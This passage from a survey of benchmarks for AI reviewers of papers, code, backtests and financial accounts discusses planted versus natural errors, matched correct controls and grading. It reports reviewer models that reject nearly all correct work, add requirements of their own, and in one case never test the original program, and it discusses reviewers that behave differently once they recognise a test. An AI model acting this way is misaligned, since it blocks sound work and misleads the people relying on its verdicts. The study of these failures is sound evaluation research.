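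Formal mathematics allows planting on a much larger scale. *FormalRx* (2026) starts with about 17,000 mathematical statements in ordinary language, each paired with a faithful translation into a formal language that a computer can check. A model altered the translations to change their meaning, which produced about 70,000 candidates. Around 56,000 of them compiled, and a second model judged that 52,521 of those contained the intended type of error. Keeping only statements that compile removes an obvious clue, since a failure to compile would reveal the error. The second model's check may skew the set towards more obvious errors by discarding those too subtle for that model to recognise.

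In a narrow enough task, planted errors can match natural ones closely. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 chains in which a model made a mistake while multiplying. The researchers cut each chain just before the mistake and drew 10,000 wrong steps from their error generator. Nearly all of the model's real mistakes appeared at least once, and the generator often gave them a high probability. Yet training on the planted errors did not teach models to correct themselves. Although it concerns training rather than testing, this result is a reason not to assume that errors which look alike will affect a model in the same way.

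### Computer code

Programmers have planted faults in code for decades, a practice called mutation testing. A tool makes a small mechanical change to a program, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and the programmer checks whether the program's tests fail. To test a reviewer instead, an evaluator can give it the changed program. In OpenAI's study of code critiques, contractors inserted the bugs by hand, which costs more than using a tool but allows subtler bugs.

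Evaluators can check a fault planted in code by running the program, which they can't do with a scientific paper. If the changed program fails a test that the original passed, the change affected the program's behavior. Without this check, evaluators would mark some correct programs as flawed, because some changes have no effect. For example, replacing < with <= makes no difference if the two numbers being compared are never equal. However, the check also excludes real faults that the tests miss, and those are the faults for which a reviewer is most useful.

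*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of planted and natural errors. It studies systems that turn a plain-language question into a database query and report the answer. A set of checks gives each answer a score, and the system withholds the answer if the score is too low. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers labelled correct. If an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so that a mismatch between query and answer would not reveal the edit.

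The system withheld every planted error of the kinds that its four rule-based checks cover, and 70–90% of the kinds that depend on a model's judgement. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced on its own.

Even that figure overstates the system's performance, because the system also withheld between a third and two fifths of the unchanged correct answers. If we treat this share as the false-alarm rate, d′ is only about 0.1 to 0.3 for natural errors, compared with roughly 0.8 to 1.7 for the planted errors that needed judgement. The score hardly separates right answers from natural errors, though it looks fairly useful on planted ones.

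The gap is probably larger here than in most benchmarks because the planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks. Every planted error was therefore of a kind that some check was designed to catch, which may not be true of natural mistakes. Still, the result agrees with what *RTLReviewBench* found for mutated chip designs. The database study recommends reporting natural errors alongside planted ones, which seems a sensible minimum for any benchmark of code reviewers.

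### FLAWS from start to finish

Xi and colleagues began with 623 machine-learning papers accepted at ICML 2025, a major conference. They used only papers first posted after January 2025, to reduce the chance that a reviewer had seen the original in training. Two models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each listed the main claims of every paper and then wrote one error for each claim. The models were told to make each error a conceptual flaw that undermines the claim, fits the surrounding text, resembles a mistake the original researchers might have made, and can be detected from the paper alone.

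One of the papers is about groups of reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's work. In the original, a reviewer's bid for a paper doubles the score that decides who reviews it. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. The new formula looks reasonable, but bids that weak could hardly produce the paper's main result, that colluders can secure up to 30% of the papers they target. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the error when it reviewed the altered paper, and Grok 4 quoted the formula as its sixth suspect passage.

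Most of the generated errors never reached the benchmark:

| Errors remaining | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing easy errors | 1,560 | 632 |
| In papers that still compile | 1,287 | 468 |
| One error chosen per paper | 448 | 265 |

Nearly all the discarded errors were removed because they were too easy to find. The model that wrote an error first judged whether reviewers would find it more than about 20% of the time, which would make it too easy. A fresh copy of the same model then received the altered paper, was told that somebody had tried to break one of its claims, and looked for the error. Xi and colleagues threw out any error that this copy found.

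Each of the 713 remaining errors is therefore one that a leading model had missed at least once. GPT 5 found 39.1% of these within ten candidates, and it would presumably have found a much higher share of all the errors originally generated. The errors seem sound, as human annotators checked 58 of them and rejected only one.

Every paper in the FLAWS test set contains a planted error, so the benchmark has no correct papers as controls and can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The test prompt doesn't mention planting, but it implies that each paper has errors by asking for the passages with the "most serious errors".

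The missing controls make the ranking of models hard to interpret. With a single guess, GPT 5 and Grok 4 are practically tied, at 9.0% and 8.8%. With up to ten guesses, GPT 5 leads by 39.1% to 23.4%, but it usually lists about nine passages and Grok 4 four or five. Across all five models, the ranking by ten-guess score is almost the same as the ranking by average list length. GPT 5 may be the more skilled reviewer, or it may just have a lower threshold for calling something an error. Testing the models on unaltered papers would help to tell which.

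### Other planters and newer models

In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted many errors in each paper instead of one. They used 220 papers chosen for talks at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2025, and an average of more than ten errors per paper passed their quality checks as valid. Of the eight error types, some, such as exaggerated rhetoric and missing ethical disclosures, are harder to call right or wrong than others, such as faulty logic and fabricated references.

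Eight models planted errors in the same papers, so the results show how much it matters which model plants the errors. In a single pass, GPT-5 found 72% of the errors it had planted itself but only 37% of those planted by GLM-4.6. An evaluator could therefore nearly double a reviewer's detection rate by choosing a different model to plant the errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at finding their own errors than other models' errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 46% of its own errors and at most 39% of any other model's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both did worse on their own errors than on average across all eight sets.

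The comparison also helps explain why errors planted by GPT-5 were harder to find in FLAWS than those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, even for other reviewers. In PaperAudit-Bench, GPT-5's errors were the easiest to find. The most likely reason for the difference is that FLAWS removed 93% of GPT-5's errors as too easy, compared with 61% of Gemini's, while PaperAudit-Bench had no such filter.

In *SciReview*, a human expert writes a research text, and a domain expert then plants a few errors in it and explains each one. The rules exclude mistakes that a reader could settle by looking something up, unsupported falsehoods, and anything that makes the text incoherent. The builders then sorted the errors into two levels of difficulty by testing them on several leading models. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% under a rule that disqualifies any run with a false positive.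 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under that rule, so which model is the better reviewer depends on how much false alarms matter.

The newer models score higher than GPT 5 did on FLAWS, although each benchmark has its own errors:

| Benchmark | Who planted the errors | Errors per paper | A leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | GPT 5: 39% |
| Tu and colleagues | eight models | more than 10 | GPT-5: 51% in a single pass |
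| *SciReview* | human experts | a few | GPT-5.4: 62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 29–60 | GPT-5.5: 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | up to 4 per copy | GPT-5.5: 81% in machine learning |

Some of the difference in the last column surely reflects a year of progress, but FLAWS is also the only one of the five that discarded every error its planting model could find.

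The number of errors planted in each paper also affects scores. Reviewer3, a commercial system, caught only 26.5% of the errors planted by Nguyen and colleagues, but it makes just five to ten comments per paper, so it can't score well when a paper contains dozens of errors. The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it read the paper in one go and 71.6% when a program fed it one passage at a time with a running summary.

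Systems still score low in 2026 when they have to write an ordinary review. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers with one planted error each, and counted an error as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The best system, built on a small model, found 27% of the errors. In some failures, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review, which suggests a problem of judgement rather than detection.

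Reviewers sometimes miss unexpected kinds of error. The best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test caught 85% of flaws in experimental design but only 47% of small changes to formulas. Reviewers can also miss citation errors because they lack access to the cited papers. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, a system that had to fetch and read those papers caught 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%.

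Training on one collection of planted errors may not help a model find those in another. Tu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on their planted errors, and it then found 57% of the errors in papers it had not seen, checking one section at a time. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran the PaperAudit-Bench reviewer built on that model, it found less than 3% of their errors in either field. Their test was harder because it used whole papers with far fewer errors, but the size of the drop suggests that the model had learned a good deal about one style of planted error.

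### Natural errors in published papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from natural errors. They started with notes on withdrawn preprints and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. More than 27,000 of these referred to a specific place in a paper. They excluded older papers and errors that a reader could not detect from the paper alone, which left 273. They then kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, which left the 91 errors in 83 papers mentioned in the first section.

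The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. The test used models available in spring 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what current reviewers can do.

Scores on SPOT and FLAWS are weak evidence that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, because the benchmarks differ in too many other ways. GPT 5's 39.1% on FLAWS, which uses planted errors, is about twice o3's 21.1% on SPOT, which uses natural ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on both and shows a similar gap, with 19.8% on FLAWS and 10.1% on SPOT, though the SPOT score is from a preview version.

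SPOT covers ten scientific fields and includes errors in images. Of its 91 errors, 27 are duplicated figures. o3 found none of these, even with four attempts, but found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs. A different mix of errors would have given o3 a very different total. By contrast, the errors in FLAWS are all changes to the text of machine-learning papers.

SPOT and FLAWS also score reviewers differently. In SPOT, a reviewer must give the right location and a description that matches the known error. In FLAWS, a reviewer only has to quote one of the affected passages among ten candidates, for any reason. In the paper on collusion, those passages include statements of the main result, so a reviewer could score by doubting that result for a reason other than the planted error.

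The two benchmarks also select errors in nearly opposite ways. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that a model had found, while SPOT includes only errors that someone has found. SPOT's errors are natural, but they aren't a random sample of natural errors because they exclude flaws that no reader has noticed. Son and colleagues also removed many cases of duplicated figures so that these wouldn't dominate the collection.

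A fair test would give the same reviewer planted and natural errors in the same kind of paper and score both by the same rule, as the database study did for queries. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* instead suggests weighting each type of planted error by how common it is in real papers. An evaluator could estimate those frequencies with the calculation from Mills's fault seeding, although that calculation fails for any type of error that no reviewer catches.

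### Visible edits, hidden flaws and recognised tests

A reviewer may flag a passage because it looks edited, without recognizing the error in it. The mangled exponent is an obvious example, but a sentence in a slightly different style could have the same effect. Either would raise the hit rate even if the reviewer didn't understand the paper. Compilers and typo filters catch the obvious cases. To test for subtler ones, an evaluator can make a harmless edit to the same passage and see whether reviewers object to that too. This is one use of the matched correct versions described in the next section.

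Nguyen and colleagues worry that the models that write and filter the errors may share tendencies with the models that review them. The benchmark could then be full of mistakes that a language model easily notices and leave out ones that a human expert would care about. Their audit of 40 errors can't show whether this happened, since it checked only whether the errors were genuine.

Deleting text leaves no odd wording behind, and it produces errors that are very hard to catch. All seven errors that no system caught in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported all measures. A careful referee might well ask about these, but a paper without them isn't necessarily wrong, so it is debatable whether a reviewer that doesn't mention their absence has missed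 an error.

Flaws already in the source can cause the opposite problem by making a good reviewer look worse. How often this happens seems to vary a lot. Such flaws explained most of the apparent false alarms in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. But when experts checked what two models had reported on a few of the SPOT papers, they found only one genuine error that the benchmark had missed, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres.

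In most benchmarks, nobody has checked whether the comments that don't concern planted errors are correct. GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and caught 66 planted errors. With more reasoning, it made 512 comments and caught 71. The second result looks better because it has more catches and fewer comments, but most of the comments in both runs concern something other than a planted error, and nobody knows how many of those are correct.

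A reviewer might also recognise that it is being tested. It could remember the original paper and notice the changes, so Zubeldia and colleagues used papers submitted after the training data of all their models ended. It could also infer that errors were planted if it found a dozen serious ones in an otherwise polished paper. The researchers kept the number of errors per copy low so that the copies would resemble real papers.

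Recognizing a planted-error test would affect a reviewer mainly by lowering its threshold for rejecting the paper. The reviewer would have good reason to think the paper is flawed, and so to reject it on weak evidence. In ordinary use, without that reason, it could let the same error through. An evaluator could check for this by asking reviewers after their verdicts whether they think someone altered the paper, then comparing the hit rates of those who said yes and those who said no.

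## Testing reviewers on correct work

Testing a reviewer on correct work as well as flawed work shows whether it detects flaws or objects to whatever it reads. The comparison is cleanest when each correct item is identical to a flawed one except for the planted error.

### Matched pairs

The two versions in a matched pair are identical except that one contains a planted flaw. The reviewer is given one version at a time and isn't told about the other. If it rejects work indiscriminately, it will reject both versions about equally often, so only a gap between the two rejection rates is evidence that it detected the flaw.

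Unless the flawed and correct work is matched, such a gap could have other causes. For example, if first-year students wrote the flawed essays in a test and their lecturers wrote the correct ones, a reviewer could score well by judging the prose.

*RTLReviewBench* has 114 matched pairs of modules, which are the building blocks of a chip design. Besides accuracy on single modules, it reports pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reviewer accepts the correct version and rejects the flawed one. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 50% accuracy but 0% pair accuracy, and one that flips a coin scores 50% and 25%. GPT-4.1 judged 70% of the modules correctly but got both versions right in only 40% of the pairs, because it rejected 59% of the correct modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 got both right in 95% of the pairs.

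The twelve models in that benchmark rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted flawed ones 59 times. Some of the mistaken objections were based on a misapplied rule of the design language, some on a requirement that the specification didn't contain, and some on syntax that is in fact legal. These mistakes are systematic. Taking the majority of five answers hardly changed the accuracy of the three models tried, because 93–94% of the modules got the same verdict all five times.

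A matched pair rules out only the shortcuts its designer thought of. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether reviewers notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. Each flawed answer has a correct twin, in which the question is dated early enough that the cited standard was still in force. A reviewer that objects to every old document will catch the flawed answer but also reject its twin. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters did almost exactly this, though it would have looked careful if judged by its hit rate alone.

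Another shortcut is to object whenever a newer document on the same subject appears alongside the cited one. Shah and colleagues therefore added correct answers that cite a standard which a newer one had amended but not replaced. The four models in the main test accepted most of these. After the runs, however, the researchers noticed that they had not controlled for how similar the abstracts were. Among documents with near-identical titles, a replacement usually repeats much of the old document's abstract (a median similarity of 0.80), while an amendment does not (0.17). The models may have been comparing abstracts instead of working out which document was in force.

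### Rigged backtests

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past data to see how it would have performed. A mistake can easily produce an impressive result, for example if the code uses tomorrow's price to decide today's trade. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* has 48 matched pairs of backtests, six for each of eight such flaws. The flawed and correct versions in each pair share the same strategy, dates, coding style and report format. The correct versions contain the safeguards a careful analyst would write, such as realistic trading costs and a gap between the data used for fitting and the data used for testing. Reviewers see each item as a prose description and, separately, as code.

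The benchmark uses three prompts. The open prompt asks for an audit without listing any flaws, and the closed prompt lists all eight. The clean-aware prompt adds that clean strategies are common. The table gives the results for the main reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Prompt | Hits, prose | False alarms, prose | Hits, code | False alarms, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 81.2% | 37.5% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
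| Closed | 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 20.8% |
| Clean-aware | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Listing the flaws raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, so it must have improved sensitivity and not just moved the threshold. Without the list, the model found all six cases of look-ahead (using future prices) in the code. But it found only one of the six strategies whose data had been prepared using the whole period, including the part reserved for testing. The list gave the model specific flaws to look for, and perhaps also helped it disregard things that weren't flaws.

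The final drop in false alarms on code, from 20.8% to 0%, could come entirely from the model raising its threshold for reporting a flaw. The model already caught every flaw with the closed prompt, so a higher threshold could remove false alarms without missing any flaws. With subtler flaws, the same sentence about clean strategies might make the reviewer miss some, but this benchmark is too easy to show whether it would. The sentence is also accurate for this test, where half the strategies are clean, but a firm whose submissions are mostly flawed would misinform its reviewer by using it.

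Under the open prompt, the model rejected more of the correct code than of the flawed code. General suspicion doesn't explain this, since it would affect both equally. The model was probably objecting to the safeguards in the correct code. In one false alarm, it complained of unrealistic trading costs and cited the line that sets realistic ones. In another, it complained of overlapping data and cited the line that prevents the overlap. A simple keyword rule, included in the benchmark for comparison, fails in the same way, flagging all of the correct code and only 25% of the flawed code. A reviewer that reacts to the topic of a line without checking what the line does would produce this pattern.

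Four models audited the code with the clean-aware prompt. DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini all caught 100% of the flaws, but their false-alarm rates were 0%, 17% and 79%. GPT-4o mini rejected 38 of the 48 correct strategies even though the prompt had told it that such strategies are common. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rejected no correct strategies and missed six flawed ones. (The role that the prompt assigns to the model also affects its false alarms, as a later section describes.)

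All the strategies are synthetic variations on a fixed set of templates. The benchmark therefore shows how much a prompt can change the false-alarm rate on this material, but the rate probably wouldn't stay at 0% on messy notebooks from a real trading desk.

### Company accounts

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, asked models whether sets of company accounts were numerically consistent. The accounts came from the annual filings of 43 large American companies. Panda made each altered version by changing a single figure, usually by 0.5% to 20%. The main test has 43 unaltered and 62 altered sets, and it includes the unaltered version of every altered set.

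| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen runs rejected 95–100% of the correct accounts, and seven of those nine rejected everything. The usual F1, based on precision and recall, would hide this. Rejecting everything scores an F1 of 74% on this test because most of the items are flawed, while Gemma 3 27B scores only 61% even though it can tell some altered accounts from unaltered ones. By the formulas in the section on scoring, Gemma and Qwen 3 235B have almost the same sensitivity (d′ of about 0.8 and 0.9, respectively) but very different thresholds (*c* of about 0.4 and −1.1).

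Most of the false alarms that Panda examined came from correct arithmetic on incomplete accounts. The test uses simplified accounts that leave out many line items but still count them in the totals. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, money owed by customers and inventory, and got $18.2 billion. The accounts give total current assets of $35.0 billion, so GPT-4.1 reported an error. The other $16.8 billion is current assets that the simplified accounts don't show. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were like this. It accepted only two sets of accounts, and in both the visible items happened to add up approximately. Its response for one of them, Berkshire Hathaway's, described the statements as consistent at the level of detail given. The same qualification would have been right for the other 41.

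The prompt probably made the mistake more likely. Its checklist includes checking whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets. For most companies they don't, and this isn't an error. Panda also wrote a version with an instruction not to assume that the visible items make up the whole total, but did not run it across the models, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would prevent.

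The checklist can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 used the same one and accepted all 43 correct sets. MiniMax M2.5 rejected everything even with a prompt that had no checklist. Models from the same company also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all 43 sets that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted. A firm that upgrades its reviewer should therefore retest the false-alarm rate.

An ordinary computer program can make the same mistake as the models. Panda wrote one that checks 15 relationships known to hold in the simplified accounts. It raised no false alarms and caught 52% of the errors in the main test. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, including sums with missing items, it caught every error but also rejected every correct set, because some of the added rules were false. A model that rejects all correct accounts may likewise be applying false rules consistently, rather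 than being more suspicious in general.

The altered accounts could also be spotted by their decimals. Changing $532 million by 0.5% produces $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. The versions in a matched pair should differ only in consistency, but these also differed in format. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4's hit rate fell from 100% to 79%, and Qwen's fell from 94% to 84%. Their false-alarm rates stayed the same, as expected, because the correct accounts had no such decimals to round. Panda did not run the rounded version on every model, so the hit rates in the table are best read as upper limits.

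### Correct programs that reviewers reject

The accounts test doesn't show whether reviewers would still reject correct work if nothing were missing from it. Short programs with written requirements come closer to testing this. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a requirement and a Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each program had a correct and a buggy version, taken from three public collections of programming tasks. Their three prompts asked for a bare yes or no, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program.

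In most cases, reviewers rejected more correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts. The shift was largest for GPT-4o on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. With the bare yes-or-no prompt, it rejected 184 correct programs and accepted 19 buggy ones. When it also had to provide an explanation and a fix, it rejected 451 correct programs and accepted no buggy ones, or about 14 more correct programs rejected for each additional buggy one caught. Mistral Small 3.1, however, rejected fewer correct programs on all three collections when it had to add an explanation.

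All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so if a model doesn't reason before answering, writing the explanation can't have caused it to reject a program. Asking for an explanation and a fix seems to be enough to lower its threshold for rejection. GPT-4o's contradictions fit this. In 93% of the 61 cases where its verdict and explanation disagreed, it rejected a program and then described it as correct.

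Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons for 4,190 rejections of correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model relied on a requirement it had added itself. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the experiment with six newer models. It also checked the labels, first by running every program against the strongest public tests (the "audited" labels), and later by comparing disputed programs with their written requirements (the "adjudicated" labels). The table gives the average false-alarm rates.

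| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, labels as released | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, labels as released | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the audited labels, all six models still rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix. Asking for an explanation alone gave an intermediate rate of 14.0%. Of the verdicts that changed, 158 went from acceptance to rejection and 22 from rejection to acceptance. The models accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs with the short prompt and 0.8% with the long one, so the extra false alarms came with almost no increase in buggy programs rejected.

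The effect is much smaller in absolute terms than in the original study because the newer models started from a far lower rate of false alarms. The relative increase is similar, as the long prompt multiplied false alarms by 1.45 in the original and by 1.37 in the replication with the same labels. The replication changed the models, their settings and the date together, so it can't show which of these made the difference, although better models seem the most natural guess.

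A false alarm can do more damage when it comes with a fix, because somebody may apply the fix. Of the fixes the models proposed for programs still classed as correct after adjudication, 29% failed the tests or did not run. In a side experiment, a coding agent from OpenAI that could run code still rejected 18% of the correct programs in one of the collections, compared with an average of 9% for the six models. According to its logs, it ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of these it ran only its own fixed version of the program, so it never tested whether the original was faulty.

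### Correct programs that were defective

With the long prompt, adjudication cut the false-alarm rate from 16.0% to 5.9% without any change in the reviewers, because many of the programs they had been counted as wrongly rejecting were defective.

The released test code for MBPP defined its checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The collection also has 533 pairs but only 91 different tasks, so each correct program appears about six times. Eight programs labeled correct failed stronger tests, and because of the repeats, a reviewer that rejected them every time was marked wrong 46 times.

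The answer key also marked some programs as buggy that reviewers were right to accept. About half of MBPP's buggy versions didn't compile, mostly because of broken indentation, which the prompt tells reviewers to ignore. With the indentation fixed, 28 of them were identical to a correct program, but the key still counted accepting them as a miss.

Stronger tests still missed some errors. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The program labelled correct returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The task's example has a similar mistake, and both passed the audit.

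The replication then examined all 135 "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected under the long prompt. It found 77 of them defective and another 29 ambiguous, and found nothing wrong with 23. Some rejections that looked like excessive doubt were therefore correct, though not always for the right reason. For 39 of the defective programs, the replication checked whether any reviewer that rejected the program had named the defect. At least one had for 29 of the programs, and none had for the other ten.

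Of the 424 programs that had passed as correct in the audit, 79 turned out to be defective. A perfect reviewer would have rejected only those 79 and so would have had a false-alarm rate of 19% under the audited labels, worse than the six models' average of 16%. Claude Opus 5.5, which the replication tested separately, had a rate of only 3.8% with the long prompt. At that rate it rejected about 16 of the 424 programs, so it must have accepted more than 60 of the 79 defective ones.

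The adjudicated false-alarm rates depend on what counts as a defect. In 29 of the 79 programs, the only defect appears at a numeric limit, for example when a number is too large for Java to store. Many human reviewers would let such a defect pass. If the key counts those 29 programs as correct, the rates rise from 3.7% and 5.9% to 5.0% and 8.7%.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* notes that its corrected false-alarm rates may be slightly too low, because it looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Suppose 20 of 100 programs labelled correct have a defect, and a reviewer rejects 10 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound ones. The reviewer's apparent false-alarm rate is 18%. If the evaluator checks only the 18 rejected programs and removes the 10 defective ones, the rate falls to 8 in 90, or 8.9%. The true rate is 8 in 80, or 10%, because the 10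 defective programs that the reviewer accepted should be removed too.

That error is small, but checking only the rejections has a worse consequence in the same example. The other ten defective programs still count as correct acceptances, though they are misses. The reviewer has caught only half of the natural errors, but its score doesn't show this, and its hit rate on planted errors could still be 99%.

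### How to audit an answer key

Evaluators can find some mistakes in an answer key before any reviewer sees the items. They can confirm that the tests are able to fail. Running one deliberately broken program would have exposed the uncalled checks in MBPP. They can also count the distinct items and check that each planted error is visible. In Panda's full collection, 119 of the 1,942 altered sets changed a figure that the displayed accounts don't include. No reviewer could have found those errors, and Panda rightly left them out of the scores.

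The answer key also has to cover the same kinds of errors that reviewers are asked to report. The key in *Eval-Pair Matrix* covered only the induced false claim, but the reviewers had to report any factual error. Of the 209 apparent false alarms, 176 were on refusals to answer or on answers that described conflicting evidence.

Items on which many reviewers disagree with the key are a good place to look for labelling errors. In *RTLReviewBench*, all twelve models accepted one module labelled as flawed. The module was sound and had failed its test only because of how the simulator handles the first instant of time. The audit found six such modules, which had accounted for half of all apparent misses. Three of them came from the same code-writing model and had made most reviewers appear to miss 30–50% of that model's bugs. With those three removed, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of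 its bugs. All twelve also rejected one module labelled as correct, whose specification did not match the reference design.

Agreement among reviewers is only a reason to check further, since models can share a mistake, as they did with the company accounts. The evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For a program, that means an input that the requirement allows and for which the output is wrong. The replication compared "correct" programs with the fixes that reviewers had proposed, and found 64 cases where the two gave different outputs on an allowed input. Under the requirement, the fix was right in 57 cases and the original program in two. The requirement didn't settle the other five, so an answer key needs a third label for such cases.

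A scientific paper can't be checked by running it, so Zubeldia and colleagues had a panel judge the reviewers' objections to their clean copies. Their false-alarm rate is the share of objections that the panel found clearly false, so it isn't comparable with the share of correct items that a reviewer rejects. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to 15 clean machine-learning papers, and 12 of them (9%) were clearly false. Those 12 could be spread over as many as 12 of the 15 papers. With longer instructions, it raised 69 objections, and 9 of them (13%) were clearly false, so the rate rose even though the number of false objections fell. The difference between the two measures probably explains much of the contrast with the chip-design benchmark, where a single false objection is enough to reject a module.

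Sometimes an evaluator can avoid labelling altogether. Shah and colleagues took their answer key from the official index of internet standards, which records when each standard was replaced and by what. They also tried a set of Indian solar-power regulations with a key built partly by AI, but that key failed their quality checks, so they drew no main conclusions from that set.

The replication mostly did not check work that the reviewers accepted. An evaluator could draw a random sample of the correct controls, including both accepted and rejected ones, and have someone search each for defects without knowing the verdicts. This would estimate how many supposedly correct items are flawed and how many of those flaws the reviewers missed. The search is slow, but the sample need not be large to reveal a problem on the scale of 79 programs in 424.

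## Checking the grader and the sample size

Reviewers usually write their objections in prose, so even with a correct answer key, a grader has to decide whether a report names the planted error. The grader can be a fixed rule, a language model or a person. A lenient grader raises every reviewer's hit rate, and one that favours a particular style of report can change the ranking.

### Matching reports to planted errors

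Suppose a loop on line 40 of a program stops one item too early, and a reviewer objects that line 40 will be slow on large inputs. A grader that checks only the location would count this as a hit, even though the reviewer flagged the line for the wrong reason.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used a scoring rule that would count this as a hit. The study planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. An objection earns 3 points for the exact line or 1 for a line within five of it, up to 4 for using the same words as the answer key, and 1 for the right type of error. Two points make a hit, so an objection to the exact line counts whatever it says. The rule can also miss correct objections. The answer key was in Korean, but in one run two thirds of the reviews from one setup were in English, which may have lowered their scores. Song did not check the matches by hand.

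In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) graded objections with a rule and a model. An objection counts as a hit if it names the right file, a line within five of the bug and a compatible type of fault. If only the file is right, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the objection. An objection to any other file counts as a false alarm without further checks, even if it describes a real flaw.

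Their best reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real pull requests. They conclude that planted bugs can overstate ability twelvefold. However, their answer key for the real cases counts every passage that the fix removed or changed as a bug, even though the fixes also include reformatting and unrelated restructuring. The same model scored 0.36 on a separate set of 50 real pull requests, with a different grader and expected comments chosen by people. Much of the drop seems to have come from the answer key and how comments were matched to it, rather than from the reviewer.

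Song's rule counts every objection outside the answer key as a false alarm, even if it describes a real flaw. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the grader sort comments into hits on the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise.

Judging these extra objections is much harder than matching reports to a list of planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of three models for both jobs. The correlations between panel members' votes were 0.90 to 0.93 when the panel had a record of the planted errors, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when a similar panel judged general objections to clean papers without a key. False-alarm rates graded this way are therefore less certain than hit rates.

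Zubeldia and colleagues checked objections to the mathematics differently, using the mathematics module of Skepthical, a reviewer they had built and were also testing. Skepthical's false-alarm rates were only 3% and 4% in the two fields. This comparison probably favours Skepthical, because its mathematical objections had been through the same kind of check before it raised them.

### Model graders and human graders

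Pereira and colleagues had three models grade the same comments from nine code reviewers. Under all three graders, reviewers found more known bugs when they could reread and revise their reports. However, for every reviewer, GPT-5.4 marked the most comments as useful and DeepSeek V4 Flash marked the fewest. Two reviewers' scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grader.

Human graders don't give a definitive answer either. Three developers labelled 60 of the comments, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 72% of the comments, so it may be about as good a grader as another developer. But all 60 comments came from one reviewer, and Pereira and colleagues checked only this grader against people.

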